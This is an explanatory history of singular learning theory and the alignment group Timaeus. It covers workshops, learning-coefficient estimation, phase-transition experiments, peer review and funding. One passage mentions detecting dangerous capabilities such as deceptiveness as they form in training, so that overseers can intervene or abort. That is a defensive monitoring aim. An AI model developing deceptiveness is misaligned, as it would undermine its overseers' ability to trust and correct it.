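The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley, helped in a small but useful way. It published Lin's notice on its blog, and the organisers streamed the first week from there. Lin, one of the announced speakers, had written his thesis on SLT more than a decade earlier and linked the summit to the older SLT community. The other speakers named in the call were Murfet, Wei, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland.

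Watanabe's participation in the summit, in person or online, is unconfirmed. The call doesn't name him as a speaker, but its list ends with "and others". Lin's notice credits him with a picture, which doesn't show that he took part.

Filan told AXRP's listeners that he had heard several people mention SLT, including Quintin Pope, an earlier guest on the podcast, before he learned about the week of lectures. He took the week off to attend, and the recordings on YouTube include his "kind of basic questions". He recalled SLT going from a curiosity to "all everyone's talking about" at some point in 2023. He was speaking, partly in jest, about people who work on existential risk from AI, so his remark is evidence that SLT became fashionable in that circle, but not that it attracted much interest elsewhere.

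Some attendees were not convinced. Garrett Baker recalls in *My hopes for alignment* that he went to Berkeley, tried some of the methods himself and got poor results. He concluded that SLT rested on a lot of mathematics with little connection to real systems, and he stopped following it for a few months. A later hackathon project on a small network that does modular addition brought him back. In November, Joar Skalse (2023) wrote in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that he had been meaning to set out his objections for almost six months, since he attended the workshop.

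The recordings reached people who had not attended the summit. Leon Lang wrote a short forum note, based entirely on one slide from a summit lecture, on how the zeta function enters the derivation of the free energy. So the part of Watanabe's argument that Hoogland had skipped was circulating among forum readers within months. Baker learned the theory from the Primer videos rather than from Carroll's posts. However, one reader of Carroll's series complained that the lecture channel led to an error page.

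### Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford

Three more meetings followed that autumn. The first was an informal workshop at the University of Amsterdam from 18 to 21 September, almost certainly the event that Timaeus later listed as an Amsterdam retreat. The programme names speakers for nine talks. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer and postdoctoral researcher at the university, gave four of them. Zach Furman, an independent alignment researcher, gave two, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Louis Jaburi and Stan van Wingerden gave one each.

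This was a more mathematical event than the Primer. The programme, *Machine Learning, Singularity Theory and Phase Transitions* (2023), refers speakers to numbered sections of Watanabe's books, and the first day runs from the basics of machine learning to the zeta function. The aim was to understand an August paper by Lau, Murfet and Wei on estimating the learning coefficient near a chosen parameter. Participants spent part of the last day trying the estimates themselves. The workshop's web page mentions developmental interpretability only as a larger research programme that the workshop would have time to cover briefly.

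The organisers also set aside time for doubts. One was why singularities should affect anything, since they take up no volume and computers store weights with limited precision. The worked example with K = w⁴ suggests part of an answer, because its interval of nearly perfect parameters at n = 10,000 was far wider than a rounding error.

The programme for the last day lists other open questions. One is how realistic Watanabe's condition on the variation of the loss is, since an example in his own book violates it. Another is what researchers can still conclude from the theory about ReLU networks. A third is whether they can use SLT to conclude anything about data unlike the training data. This may have been the most important question of the week for alignment researchers, because the agent in the coin game went wrong only after researchers had moved the coin.

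Timaeus also lists a hackathon on developmental interpretability in Melbourne in October, and gives no details of it.

The third meeting was a week-long conference at Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, from 5 to 12 November 2023. Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) invited applications on 25 August in *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*. Attendance was free, the Abbey provided beds and meals, and every place was filled. Participants did not have to accept the arguments for existential risk from AI. The organisers said they believed superintelligent AI to be a serious danger, but they welcomed people who wanted to learn or contribute "on their own terms". This made it easier for mathematicians who liked the theory but doubted its purpose to attend.

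At least one piece of research seems to have come out of that week. Murfet told AXRP that he and Troiani had an idea at a meeting in Wytham organised by Gietelink Oldenziel, van Wingerden and Hoogland, presumably this one. Several alignment researchers had tried to guess what training favours by assuming that it prefers programs with short descriptions. In the simplest case, where the excess loss is a sum of squares, λ leads to the same preference. But if the machine that runs the program sometimes makes errors, λ also favours programs that still work when a step goes slightly wrong, so a longer program can beat a shorter, more fragile one. Murfet proved this kind of preference for Turing machines, an abstract model of computation, and warned against treating the result as a direct description of neural networks.

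### The founding of Timaeus

The people who announced Timaeus in October 2023 had been planning it since June, the month the summit began. The four members of its core team were already working together publicly in August, when they signed the Oxford invitation.

Timaeus listed Murfet as research director and Hoogland as executive director, with Van Wingerden responsible for operations and finances and Gietelink Oldenziel for strategy and outreach. Murfet remained a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Gietelink Oldenziel was by now a doctoral student at University College London. Hoogland and Van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology company before he turned to AI safety, and after MATS he had been a research assistant in David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. Van Wingerden had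 been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.

Copies of the announcement differ on how far Murfet belonged to the new organisation as well as to his university. One calls him research director, while another gives him no title and credits him with establishing the research agenda to which the organisation contributes. Both credit him with the scientific direction.

The founders named Timaeus after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. They wrote that Plato's theory was wrong but contained the beginnings of a good idea, that mathematics is unreasonably effective at explaining nature. They said they aimed to make breakthroughs in alignment with ideas from mathematics and the sciences, beginning with SLT and developmental interpretability. The organisation had no central office at first. Its members worked together through online seminars and a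 Discord server, much as metauni had, and met in person at workshops. Timaeus had just hired its first research assistants, including Sai Niranjan and George Wang.

The announcement also lists thirteen active collaborators, most of them from the existing Melbourne circle. Wei and five doctoral students, among them Lau and Troiani, were at the university. Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts had studied there under Murfet. Pepin Lehalleur and Furman had both lectured at the Amsterdam workshop. The other three were a mathematical physicist, a neuroscientist and an independent alignment researcher. The list doesn't include Watanabe or Lin.

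The announcement of Timaeus received 188 points on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, while the invitation to Oxford on van Wingerden and colleagues' page received 33. Votes are a crude measure, and a new organisation naturally attracts more votes than a call for applications.

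## What had to change before the theory could be used on neural networks?

Before anyone could apply Watanabe's theorem to a network in training, the Melbourne group and its new collaborators had to choose a feature of training that the theorem might explain and find a way to estimate λ for networks far too large to calculate it exactly.

### A proposal modelled on developmental biology

On 12 July 2023, less than two weeks after the Berkeley summit, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* to study a network the way a developmental biologist studies an animal, explaining the adult body by following the main steps of its growth from an embryo. Most work in mechanistic interpretability starts from the finished network and tries to identify its parts. The four researchers, who announced Timaeus three months later, wanted to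 find the moments in training when new structure forms, work out what has formed, and use these steps to explain the final network.

They called these moments phase transitions. Their main examples came from toy models of superposition and from the formation of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. They expected transitions to be easy to find because measurable quantities change sharply during them. They wrote that biology is possible only because all mice have the same internal organs, even though each mouse is unique, and they hoped that different networks would likewise pass through the same transitions.

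For alignment, the modest aim was to tell evaluators when and where to look inside a network. A more ambitious aim was to intervene, or abort training, when a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness began to form. One commenter thought the post undersold this argument. A network changes slowly between transitions, so an observer can extrapolate and has time to react, but extrapolation fails when the change is sudden.

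All of this depended on the working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for researchers to organise their study of the whole network around them. Hoogland and colleagues made testing it an immediate priority. Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work Murfet had found easy to follow, later reviewed the post and called the programme one of the most interesting in alignment, but she was not convinced that phase transitions should be its main focus. She thought SLT might explain why networks do well on new data whether or not transitions matter, and that this deserved more emphasis.

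The post also made a bolder conjecture, that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. It acknowledged that SLT defines its transitions for the whole posterior, whereas a single training run is more like one particle in physics, where phase transitions occur in large collections of particles.

### A Bayesian phase transition

Suppose region A of the parameter space has a lowest loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and region B has a lowest loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. B is more accurate and more complex. Leaving out constants, the free energy of each region is n times its lowest loss plus λ log n.

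| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 535.2 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | about even |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, near n = 7,100. With fewer data points, B's lower loss does not outweigh its greater complexity.

The change is abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. Between about 6,830 and about 7,350 data points, the odds go from ten to one for A to ten to one for B.

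This kind of crossing happens only if the more accurate region has the higher λ. If B had both a lower loss and a lower λ, and no disadvantage in the constants, the posterior would give it more probability from the start. A constant of 3 against B would delay the crossing to about n = 7,430.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Applying this calculation to a network requires λ for the neighbourhood of one particular parameter. Lau, Murfet and Wei defined this local λ in August 2023, in the paper that the Amsterdam workshop studied, and Zach Furman and George Wang joined them for a longer version. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the λ given by Watanabe's volume definition inside a small ball around w*, a parameter with the lowest loss in that ball.

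In terms of information, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter near w* each time the small error permitted in the loss is halved. This is half a bit for the quadratic solution in the earlier example and a quarter of a bit for the quartic one.

Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues adapted Watanabe's WBIC, which estimates λ from an average loss at a raised temperature.

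1. Start at the trained parameter w* and record its loss, Lₙ(w*).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data. Move the weights a little downhill, pull them slightly back towards w*, and add random noise.
3. Repeat this many times, discard the early part of the path, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the starting loss.
5. Multiply the difference by n / log n.

With β = 1/log n, each move in the second step is

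Δw = (ε/2) [ −nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where ∇L is the gradient on the batch, ε is now the step size, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the path − Lₙ(w*)).

If the sampler works, it visits parameters near w* in proportion to Watanabe's flattened posterior. The average loss per data point then exceeds its starting value by about λ log n / n, so multiplying this excess by n / log n gives an estimate of λ. For n = 10,000, the multiplier is about 1,086. The average excess is 0.00046 for the quadratic solution and 0.00023 for the quartic one, so the estimates are 0.50 and 0.25, which are the correct values.

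The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Traditional samplers compute gradients over the whole data set at every step. SGLD uses a batch, so each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, which made the estimate practical for large networks.

The derivation replaces the strict boundary of the ball with a pull towards w*, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this gives the same λ under suitable conditions. The theory also requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss over the whole data distribution, but the weights of a network halfway through training usually aren't at one.

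### Tuning the sampler

Lau and colleagues found the step size ε to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't explore far enough and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the computation fail. They suggest monitoring an acceptance probability, which statisticians use to reject bad steps in related samplers, and tuning ε until its average is between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their appendix recommends a larger step when the probability is too low. This seems to be a slip, since by their own account large steps cause the errors.)

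The sampler also has to run for enough steps. The loss rises as the sampler moves away from w*, and researchers should start averaging only once it has stopped rising. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be much too low.

Choosing γ involves a compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as covering the volume of one minimum without including its neighbours. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can wander to a point with lower loss than w*, and the estimate may turn negative, but if it is too strong, the estimate depends mostly on the pull itself. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases.

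Raising γ can lower the estimate much more for one solution than for another, as the two solutions from the worked example show. At n = 10,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler would give 0.50 for the quadratic solution and 0.247 for the quartic. At γ = 100, the quadratic estimate falls only to 0.48, but the quartic one falls to 0.10. The quartic estimate falls more because that solution is flatter, so its nearly perfect parameters extend further from w*. A badly chosen γ can therefore distort the comparison between two solutions as well as the individual estimates.

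### Checks against known values

Researchers can test the estimator only where they know the correct value of λ. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi gave them many such cases with a formula for λ in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Her formula extends the two-matrix case that she and Watanabe had solved in 2005.

Lau and colleagues generated several hundred of these networks at random, with sizes from about a thousand parameters to a hundred million. The smallest needed 10,000 sampling steps, while the largest needed 50,000 and a step size 25 times smaller than the smallest used. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across the whole range, including when they started from a parameter that SGD had found instead of a known perfect one. Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable.

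This surprised Murfet, who told Filan that he had been extremely pessimistic about estimating λ at such a scale because he doubts anyone will ever sample the posterior of a large network accurately. His explanation is that λ may depend on robust features of the posterior that even a crude sampler can pick up. He added that deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones in important ways, and that for language models "we have basically no idea" whether the absolute values are right. He trusted changes in the estimate more than its size.

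Such comparisons can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small images, varying one training setting at a time and using five random seeds for each choice. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each gave lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on test images. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't distinguish them. The pattern fits the idea that these settings push SGD towards simpler solutions, though nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18.

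Later tests of the estimator's accuracy were less reassuring. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares five samplers on a benchmark with known local geometry, using models of up to about a hundred million parameters. The most effective was a variant of SGLD that uses RMSProp to adjust the step size separately for each weight. The paper concludes that samplers can recover real local information even though no theorem guarantees that they sample the whole posterior well.

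*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) reports larger errors. Its models are polynomial networks with only two parameters, which the layers share, and an algorithm calculates λ exactly. SGLD underestimated λ in every configuration. With quadratic activations, the error grew from 9.7% for one layer to 75.2% for five, and the sampler became numerically unstable on the largest models.

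The likely reason is that these minima are so flat. The tests used 10,000 steps with ε = 0.00001, and if ε is the variance of the noise, as in the formula above, noise alone moves a weight by only about 0.3 over the whole path. A very flat valley can be wider than that. The published settings were also the same for all the models, contrary to Lau and colleagues' advice, so better tuning might have reduced the error. But someone studying a real network couldn't detect the problem this way, because they would have no exact value to compare with the estimate.

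Subtracting the starting loss is another weak point, because an error in it shifts the whole estimate. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the variance of the loss instead of its average. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, and in the simplest cases the variance of n / log n times the loss under the flattened posterior is λ. However, noise in each loss measurement increases the variance, so the method has to correct for it. The paper tests the method on the excess losses u² and u²v², with a hidden constant and random noise added.

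Researchers also run the estimator in different ways. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD needed tuning just to remain numerically stable. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on bracket sequences that used chains of 160 to 210 steps and averaged over every step, including the burn-in that Lau and colleagues discard. The multiplier nβ was set to 1.77, whereas n / log n was at least 8,700 in the deep linear tests. The sampler responds only weakly to the loss at such a low value. Its estimates may be useful for comparing parts of one network, but they are not comparable with values from the other tests.

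### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, October 2023) gave the first detailed comparison between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training. It used a network that compresses six numbers to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Only one input is non-zero at a time, and the network has twelve weights and six biases.

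The weights give each of the six inputs an arrow in the plane, and the network confuses inputs whose arrows point in similar directions. Good solutions therefore spread the arrows out. Chen and colleagues proved that several solutions whose arrow tips form a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the hexagon each input has its own arrow, while in the pentagon only five do and the network ignores the sixth.

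Here, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters that the figure fixes. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon fixes 17 of the 18 parameters, and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 fixed parameters, so λ = 14/2 = 7.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
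| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant from the prior | 3.62 | 6.38 |

Like region B above, the hexagon is more accurate and more complex. Its constant is larger because its weights are larger, and the prior gives small weights higher probability. The free energies cross when 0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75, which gives n = 601.

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, with a slower but more accurate method than SGLD. They generated ten data sets at each size and classified every sample by the number of corners. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 data points, close to the prediction.

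This is good evidence that the free energy formula can work at realistic sample sizes, at least in a very small network. But the agreement depends partly on the constant, which the formula does not supply. Chen and colleagues assumed that it came mainly from the prior. Without the constant, the predicted crossing would be near n = 445, well outside the observed range.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points, starting close to a square so that the runs would pass through solutions with high loss. Most of the 30 runs showed no transition. In those that did, the loss stayed flat near one critical point, then dropped to the level of another. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, and these too spent most of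 their time near the known critical points.

Chen and colleagues call such a move a dynamical transition. They propose that each one in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a shift of the posterior between the same two regions at some sample size. A posterior shift need not have a matching transition in training, because SGD moves in small steps and may not reach a region that is far away or behind a high barrier.

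The results support the hypothesis only in part. They show that the same critical points organise both Bayesian learning and SGD in this network, but give weaker evidence that the transitions themselves correspond. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition they had confirmed most clearly in the posterior. They did see it go from a kind of square to the pentagon. The formula puts that crossing at about n = 380, but they considered their classification of posterior samples increasingly unreliable below n = 400. They also had to estimate the square's λ with SGLD, and the loss isn't analytic there, so Watanabe's theorem does not strictly apply. Their analysis of two other transitions between kinds of square was inconclusive.

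### Do S-shaped loss curves count?

According to the announcement of Timaeus in the same month, it was established that phase transitions exist in neural network training, but nobody knew how common they are. A reader asked in the comments whether this was established for anything beyond toy networks. Larger networks clearly show S-shaped loss curves, which are flat, then steep, then flat again. But the reader pointed out that a phase transition in physics involves a change in the minimum of some energy, and that an S-shaped curve can have other causes.

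The reader suggested instead that a network may need several components before any of them is useful. Suppose it has to learn two weights whose product is 1, and both start near zero. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so learning is slow at first and speeds up as both grow. It slows again near the target. If the weights start equal, their product follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The reader suspected that induction heads form in a similar way.

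A member of the team answered with the distinction Chen and colleagues had drawn between transitions of the posterior, which are phase transitions in the physicist's sense, and those of a training run, which belong to the theory of dynamical systems. For large enough n, the main requirement for a Bayesian transition to lie behind a dynamical one is that λ be higher at the end than at the start. Researchers can estimate both values, which lets them gather evidence in networks where a proof would be very hard. The team member conceded that Bayesian transitions had not been established in non-toy networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

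The reader accepted the distinction and asked people to say which meaning they intend. The request was fair because the proposed test is easy to pass. Ignoring constants, any two regions will swap rank by posterior weight at some n if the more accurate one has the higher λ. That n may be too small for the formula to hold. A third region may also have far more posterior weight than both, and Chen and colleagues still count the swap as a local transition. A falling loss with a rising LLC is therefore compatible with a Bayesian transition but does not demonstrate one.

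### SGD is not Bayesian sampling

The deeper objection is that nobody has shown that training behaves like Bayesian learning. In the theory, n is the number of data points, and the posterior at each n already takes all of them fully into account. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, n stayed at 1,000 while the number of steps grew. By their formula, the posterior at n = 1,000 strongly favours the hexagon over the pentagon, yet none of the transitions they list ended at a hexagon. Their choice of starting point may explain some of this, but the posterior doesn't depend on where training starts.

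Filan raised a related problem with Murfet. Large initial weights can keep a network close to a fixed set of features, while small ones can make it learn in stages. Yet if initial weights correspond to the prior, they should affect only the constant term of the free energy. Murfet had not studied the question, but he guessed that the constant term could account for the difference at the sample sizes people use, since it had been significant in the toy model.

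Murfet had some grounds for expecting a connection between SLT and neural network training. Deep linear networks with small initial weights tend to find a rough, low-rank solution first, then move to higher ranks as needed. SLT describes the same progression as a series of steps towards lower loss and higher λ. However, Murfet told Filan that the theory is only partial even for deep linear networks, and that extending it to networks in general is a big leap. He also expected the comparison to work better for two similar solutions, where training could take more than one next step, than for two solutions in distant parts of the parameter space.

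His main reply was that the LLC is meaningful however the network reached its trained weights, because it measures how much the loss rises when someone disturbs those weights. He said that if the LLC keeps changing when other methods show new structure forming, people will use it, and the question of whether SGD provably matches the posterior will come to seem "a little bit academic".

The reply justifies using the LLC as a measuring tool, and researchers have used it this way on language models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual components. Critics deny that such measurements confirm SLT. The reply also doesn't recover the prediction that first attracted alignment researchers, because that requires a rule for which solutions SGD tends to find. Lau and colleagues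 say that λ's role in selecting solutions is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to SGD.

The same gap remains in the theory's extension to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that a generalised posterior over policies concentrates according to the LLC of the regret, and from this they predict that SGD will move from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones. In a gridworld, a small artificial environment of squares, regret fell sharply at certain points in training while the LLC rose. The theorem covers the posterior, so the evidence that SGD follows the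 same order comes from this experiment.

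## What did academic collaboration give Timaeus?

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, nobody had shown that SGD follows the free energy formula in anything larger than a toy network. The organisation nevertheless had research money, a professor setting its scientific direction and a list of academic collaborators. Academic ties could have helped it cite theorems proved by people with no stake in alignment, share authorship with a university group, pass peer review, win the confidence of funders and advisers, and recruit researchers. The evidence is strongest for funding, because the funders publish their figures.

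### Theorems from outside the field

Watanabe proved the free energy formula for statisticians years before alignment researchers took an interest in it, so nobody could suspect him of shaping it to suit their agenda. Timaeus later benefited in a similar way from Miki Aoyagi's formula, which Lau and colleagues used to check their estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC).

A funder of alignment research would care about claims that the theorems did not cover. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) called SLT mathematically established but listed two open questions: whether researchers could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. Proofs about an ideal posterior could not answer either question.

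They did help SLT compare favorably with other mathematical approaches to alignment. Garrett Baker, who attended the Berkeley summit, compared it in *My hopes for alignment* with infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should reason about a world bigger than itself. He found Kosoy's work insightful but thought it assumed too much about what agents and values are, and he was uneasy that nobody had built the agents it describes. SLT assumed less and applied to networks that already existed.

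### The Melbourne group's part

Much of Timaeus's early research came from the university. Timaeus said in its progress report that the first two papers on its list were mostly or entirely finished before it launched, and that the rest were joint work between its own staff, Murfet's group and independent researchers.

The founders drew on Murfet's academic standing when they asked for funding. Their 2023 proposal on the funding site Manifund listed his dozens of articles in mathematical physics, algebraic geometry, the theory of computation and machine learning as part of the team's track record. It also listed a series of LessWrong posts by Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, and the Berkeley summit, which had drawn roughly 140 participants online and 40 in person and produced over 30 hours of recorded lectures.

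The proposal also promised academic papers. It called them the "unit of work" and said the team would submit them to machine-learning conferences or journals. The team planned to finish analyzing toy models of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and then look for transitions in a range of other networks. It expected to know after six months whether developmental interpretability was viable.

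### Who paid first, and why

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. In August 2023, four regrantors gave the team $143,200, though Timaeus announced the grant as $142,000. Evan Hubinger gave the most, and the others were Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Weinberg had offered to add 10% to other regrantors' contributions, and Hubinger accepted.

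Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Kidd was its co-director, so two of the four funders came from the programme that had trained the applicant. When Timaeus launched, it named Hubinger and David "Davidad" Dalrymple as its two advisers. Hubinger had been mentor, main funder and adviser within about a year, so his judgement of the people involved was well informed but not independent.

*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) gave Manifund's reasons for liking the grant. Applying SLT to alignment was largely unexplored, and the proposal explained why phase transitions might matter and included a solid six-month plan. The strong version of the thesis might well be false but would be important if true. Richardson also thought the team was capable, and mentioned its experience in machine-learning research and in running the summit. He saw Hubinger's private knowledge of Hoogland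 as exactly what regranting is meant to use.

This list does not include Murfet's professorship or Watanabe's theorems. They may have influenced Hubinger, who could judge the mathematics better than Richardson, but Manifund publicly justified the grant by citing the idea, the plan and a mentor's trust. Richardson was writing almost two years later and said he was not well placed to form his own view of the research.

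Hoogland and Manifund both say the first grant made later ones easier to get. Hoogland told Richardson that it let the team start months earlier and showed other funders who was backing the work and why. He was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in later funding. Manifund (2025) likewise credits early public comments by Hubinger and Kidd with helping Timaeus raise more money. Both had reason to say so, since Manifund was raising money for regranting and Hoogland was thanking a donor. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found the other money anyway.

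### Later grants

| When | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through two grant programmes | $455,400 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy, two grants | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, by Manifund's account | about $2 million |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $276,000, mostly conditional |

The second row is the sum of two entries in a table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Timaeus received $426,000 through the fund and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants. In the same round, Tallinn also gave $20,000 to the organisers of the SLT summit and $50,900 to Carroll's work on developmental interpretability. Tallinn was therefore funding a large part of the community around the theory. The fund says its process favours projects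 that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that every adviser likes, so a grant does not imply that the advisers agreed.

Timaeus was still short of money in early 2024. It had enough to last until October and was paying its staff well below the usual rates in AI safety research. In its second request to Manifund, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough to extend its runway from six months to about a year. It offered to apply its methods to immediate safety problems, whereas its first proposal had only offered to find out whether they worked.

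The grants of January 2025 came to about two and a half times everything Timaeus had raised in 2023. According to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended them because SLT might explain how data and architecture determine how a model generalises, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The endorsement is cautious, but it comes from a large foundation and concerns the scientific question itself. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists two 2025 grants to Timaeus from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $1.5 million is presumably the January money, and Manifund is the only source here for the $2 million.

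Support among Tallinn's advisers was narrower in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $206,000 depended on matching donations from others. Three advisers in a specialised track accounted for $195,000 of the total, the six in the main track for $80,000, and a simulated adviser, built from the average of everyone's preferences, for $1,000. The last figure is hard to interpret because each adviser's allocation depends on what the others have already given.

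### The study of in-context learning

Timaeus's largest piece of research in its first months was *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues released in February 2024. Four of its six authors, Murfet, Wei, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts, came from the Melbourne group. The team wanted to know whether the LLC could reveal stages in the training of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

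They trained two small networks. The first had about 3 million parameters, in two layers of attention, and learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression inside its prompt. Each prompt contained example pairs of x and y, related by a hidden rule y = t·x plus noise, and the network had to predict y for a new x. Since t changed from prompt to prompt, the network had to infer it from the examples instead of memorising it.

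The team saved each network at many points during training and estimated the LLC at each one. They drew a boundary between two stages where the LLC curve levelled off. They then ran separate tests to find out what the network had learned in each stage, such as comparing its predictions with word-pair frequencies or checking whether an attention head attended to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The language model trained for 50,000 steps, in roughly these stages:

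| Steps | What formed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions from common pairs of tokens |
| 900 to 6,500 | Predictions from longer common phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | The first parts of the induction mechanism |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Working induction heads |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No distinct new structure that the team could identify |

The regression network first predicted the average answer regardless of its prompt, then learned to use the examples in the prompt. Later in training, its LLC fell over long stretches while the loss hardly changed.

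A second method did not use the LLC. The team recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, used principal component analysis to reduce the records to a few dimensions, and looked for turns in the resulting path. Timaeus thought the two methods together might one day reveal a model's capabilities automatically, without researchers having to choose what to test for.

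The study was an advance on the work with pentagons and hexagons. It used actual text, and the LLC revealed changes that a plot of the loss would have hidden. The behavioural tests also gave the stages a meaning that did not depend on SLT.

The results also weakened the original proposal. Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues had expected sudden transitions, but the stage in which induction heads formed took 8,500 steps, a sixth of the run. Timaeus acknowledged that the changes were not necessarily fast in SGD steps and began to call them "developmental stages", a term from biology. It no longer predicted that all structure forms this way, only that enough of the important structure does. Richardson's later statement that the key insight about phase transitions "has been validated" goes further than Timaeus did. The stages are consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but the falling LLC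 in the regression network does not fit the simple pattern in which loss falls as complexity rises.

### Peer review

The main papers passed peer review, though some took a long time. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* published the Melbourne group's 2020 paper, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. In 2025, the paper that introduced the LLC appeared at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, nearly two years after its first version. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted the study of attention heads by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues the same year. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* also published the in-context learning study that year, under a new title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

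These venues have no connection with alignment funding, so their decisions are the most independent endorsement that Timaeus's research has received, but the endorsement is limited. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, and tells them not to require that a paper be important. None of the four papers tests a method for making an AI system safer.

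The dates also show that peer review cannot explain the early funding. The Manifund regrantors and Tallinn's advisers made their decisions in 2023, when a journal or conference had accepted only one of these papers, a Melbourne group paper that predates Timaeus. They could rely on Murfet's earlier publications in other fields, preprints and people they trusted.

### What convinced Garrett Baker

Baker's account offers a rough test of whether mathematics or experiments persuaded people. He arrived in Berkeley already wanting a mathematical approach to alignment and heard the theory from the people who knew it best, but he left unconvinced, partly because his own project there had failed. As he remembered it, the quantity he was estimating varied too much to correlate with the one he was measuring.

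Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob changed his mind that autumn with a weekend hackathon project. They studied small networks that do modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers below p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Researchers had chosen this task because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets new ones right.

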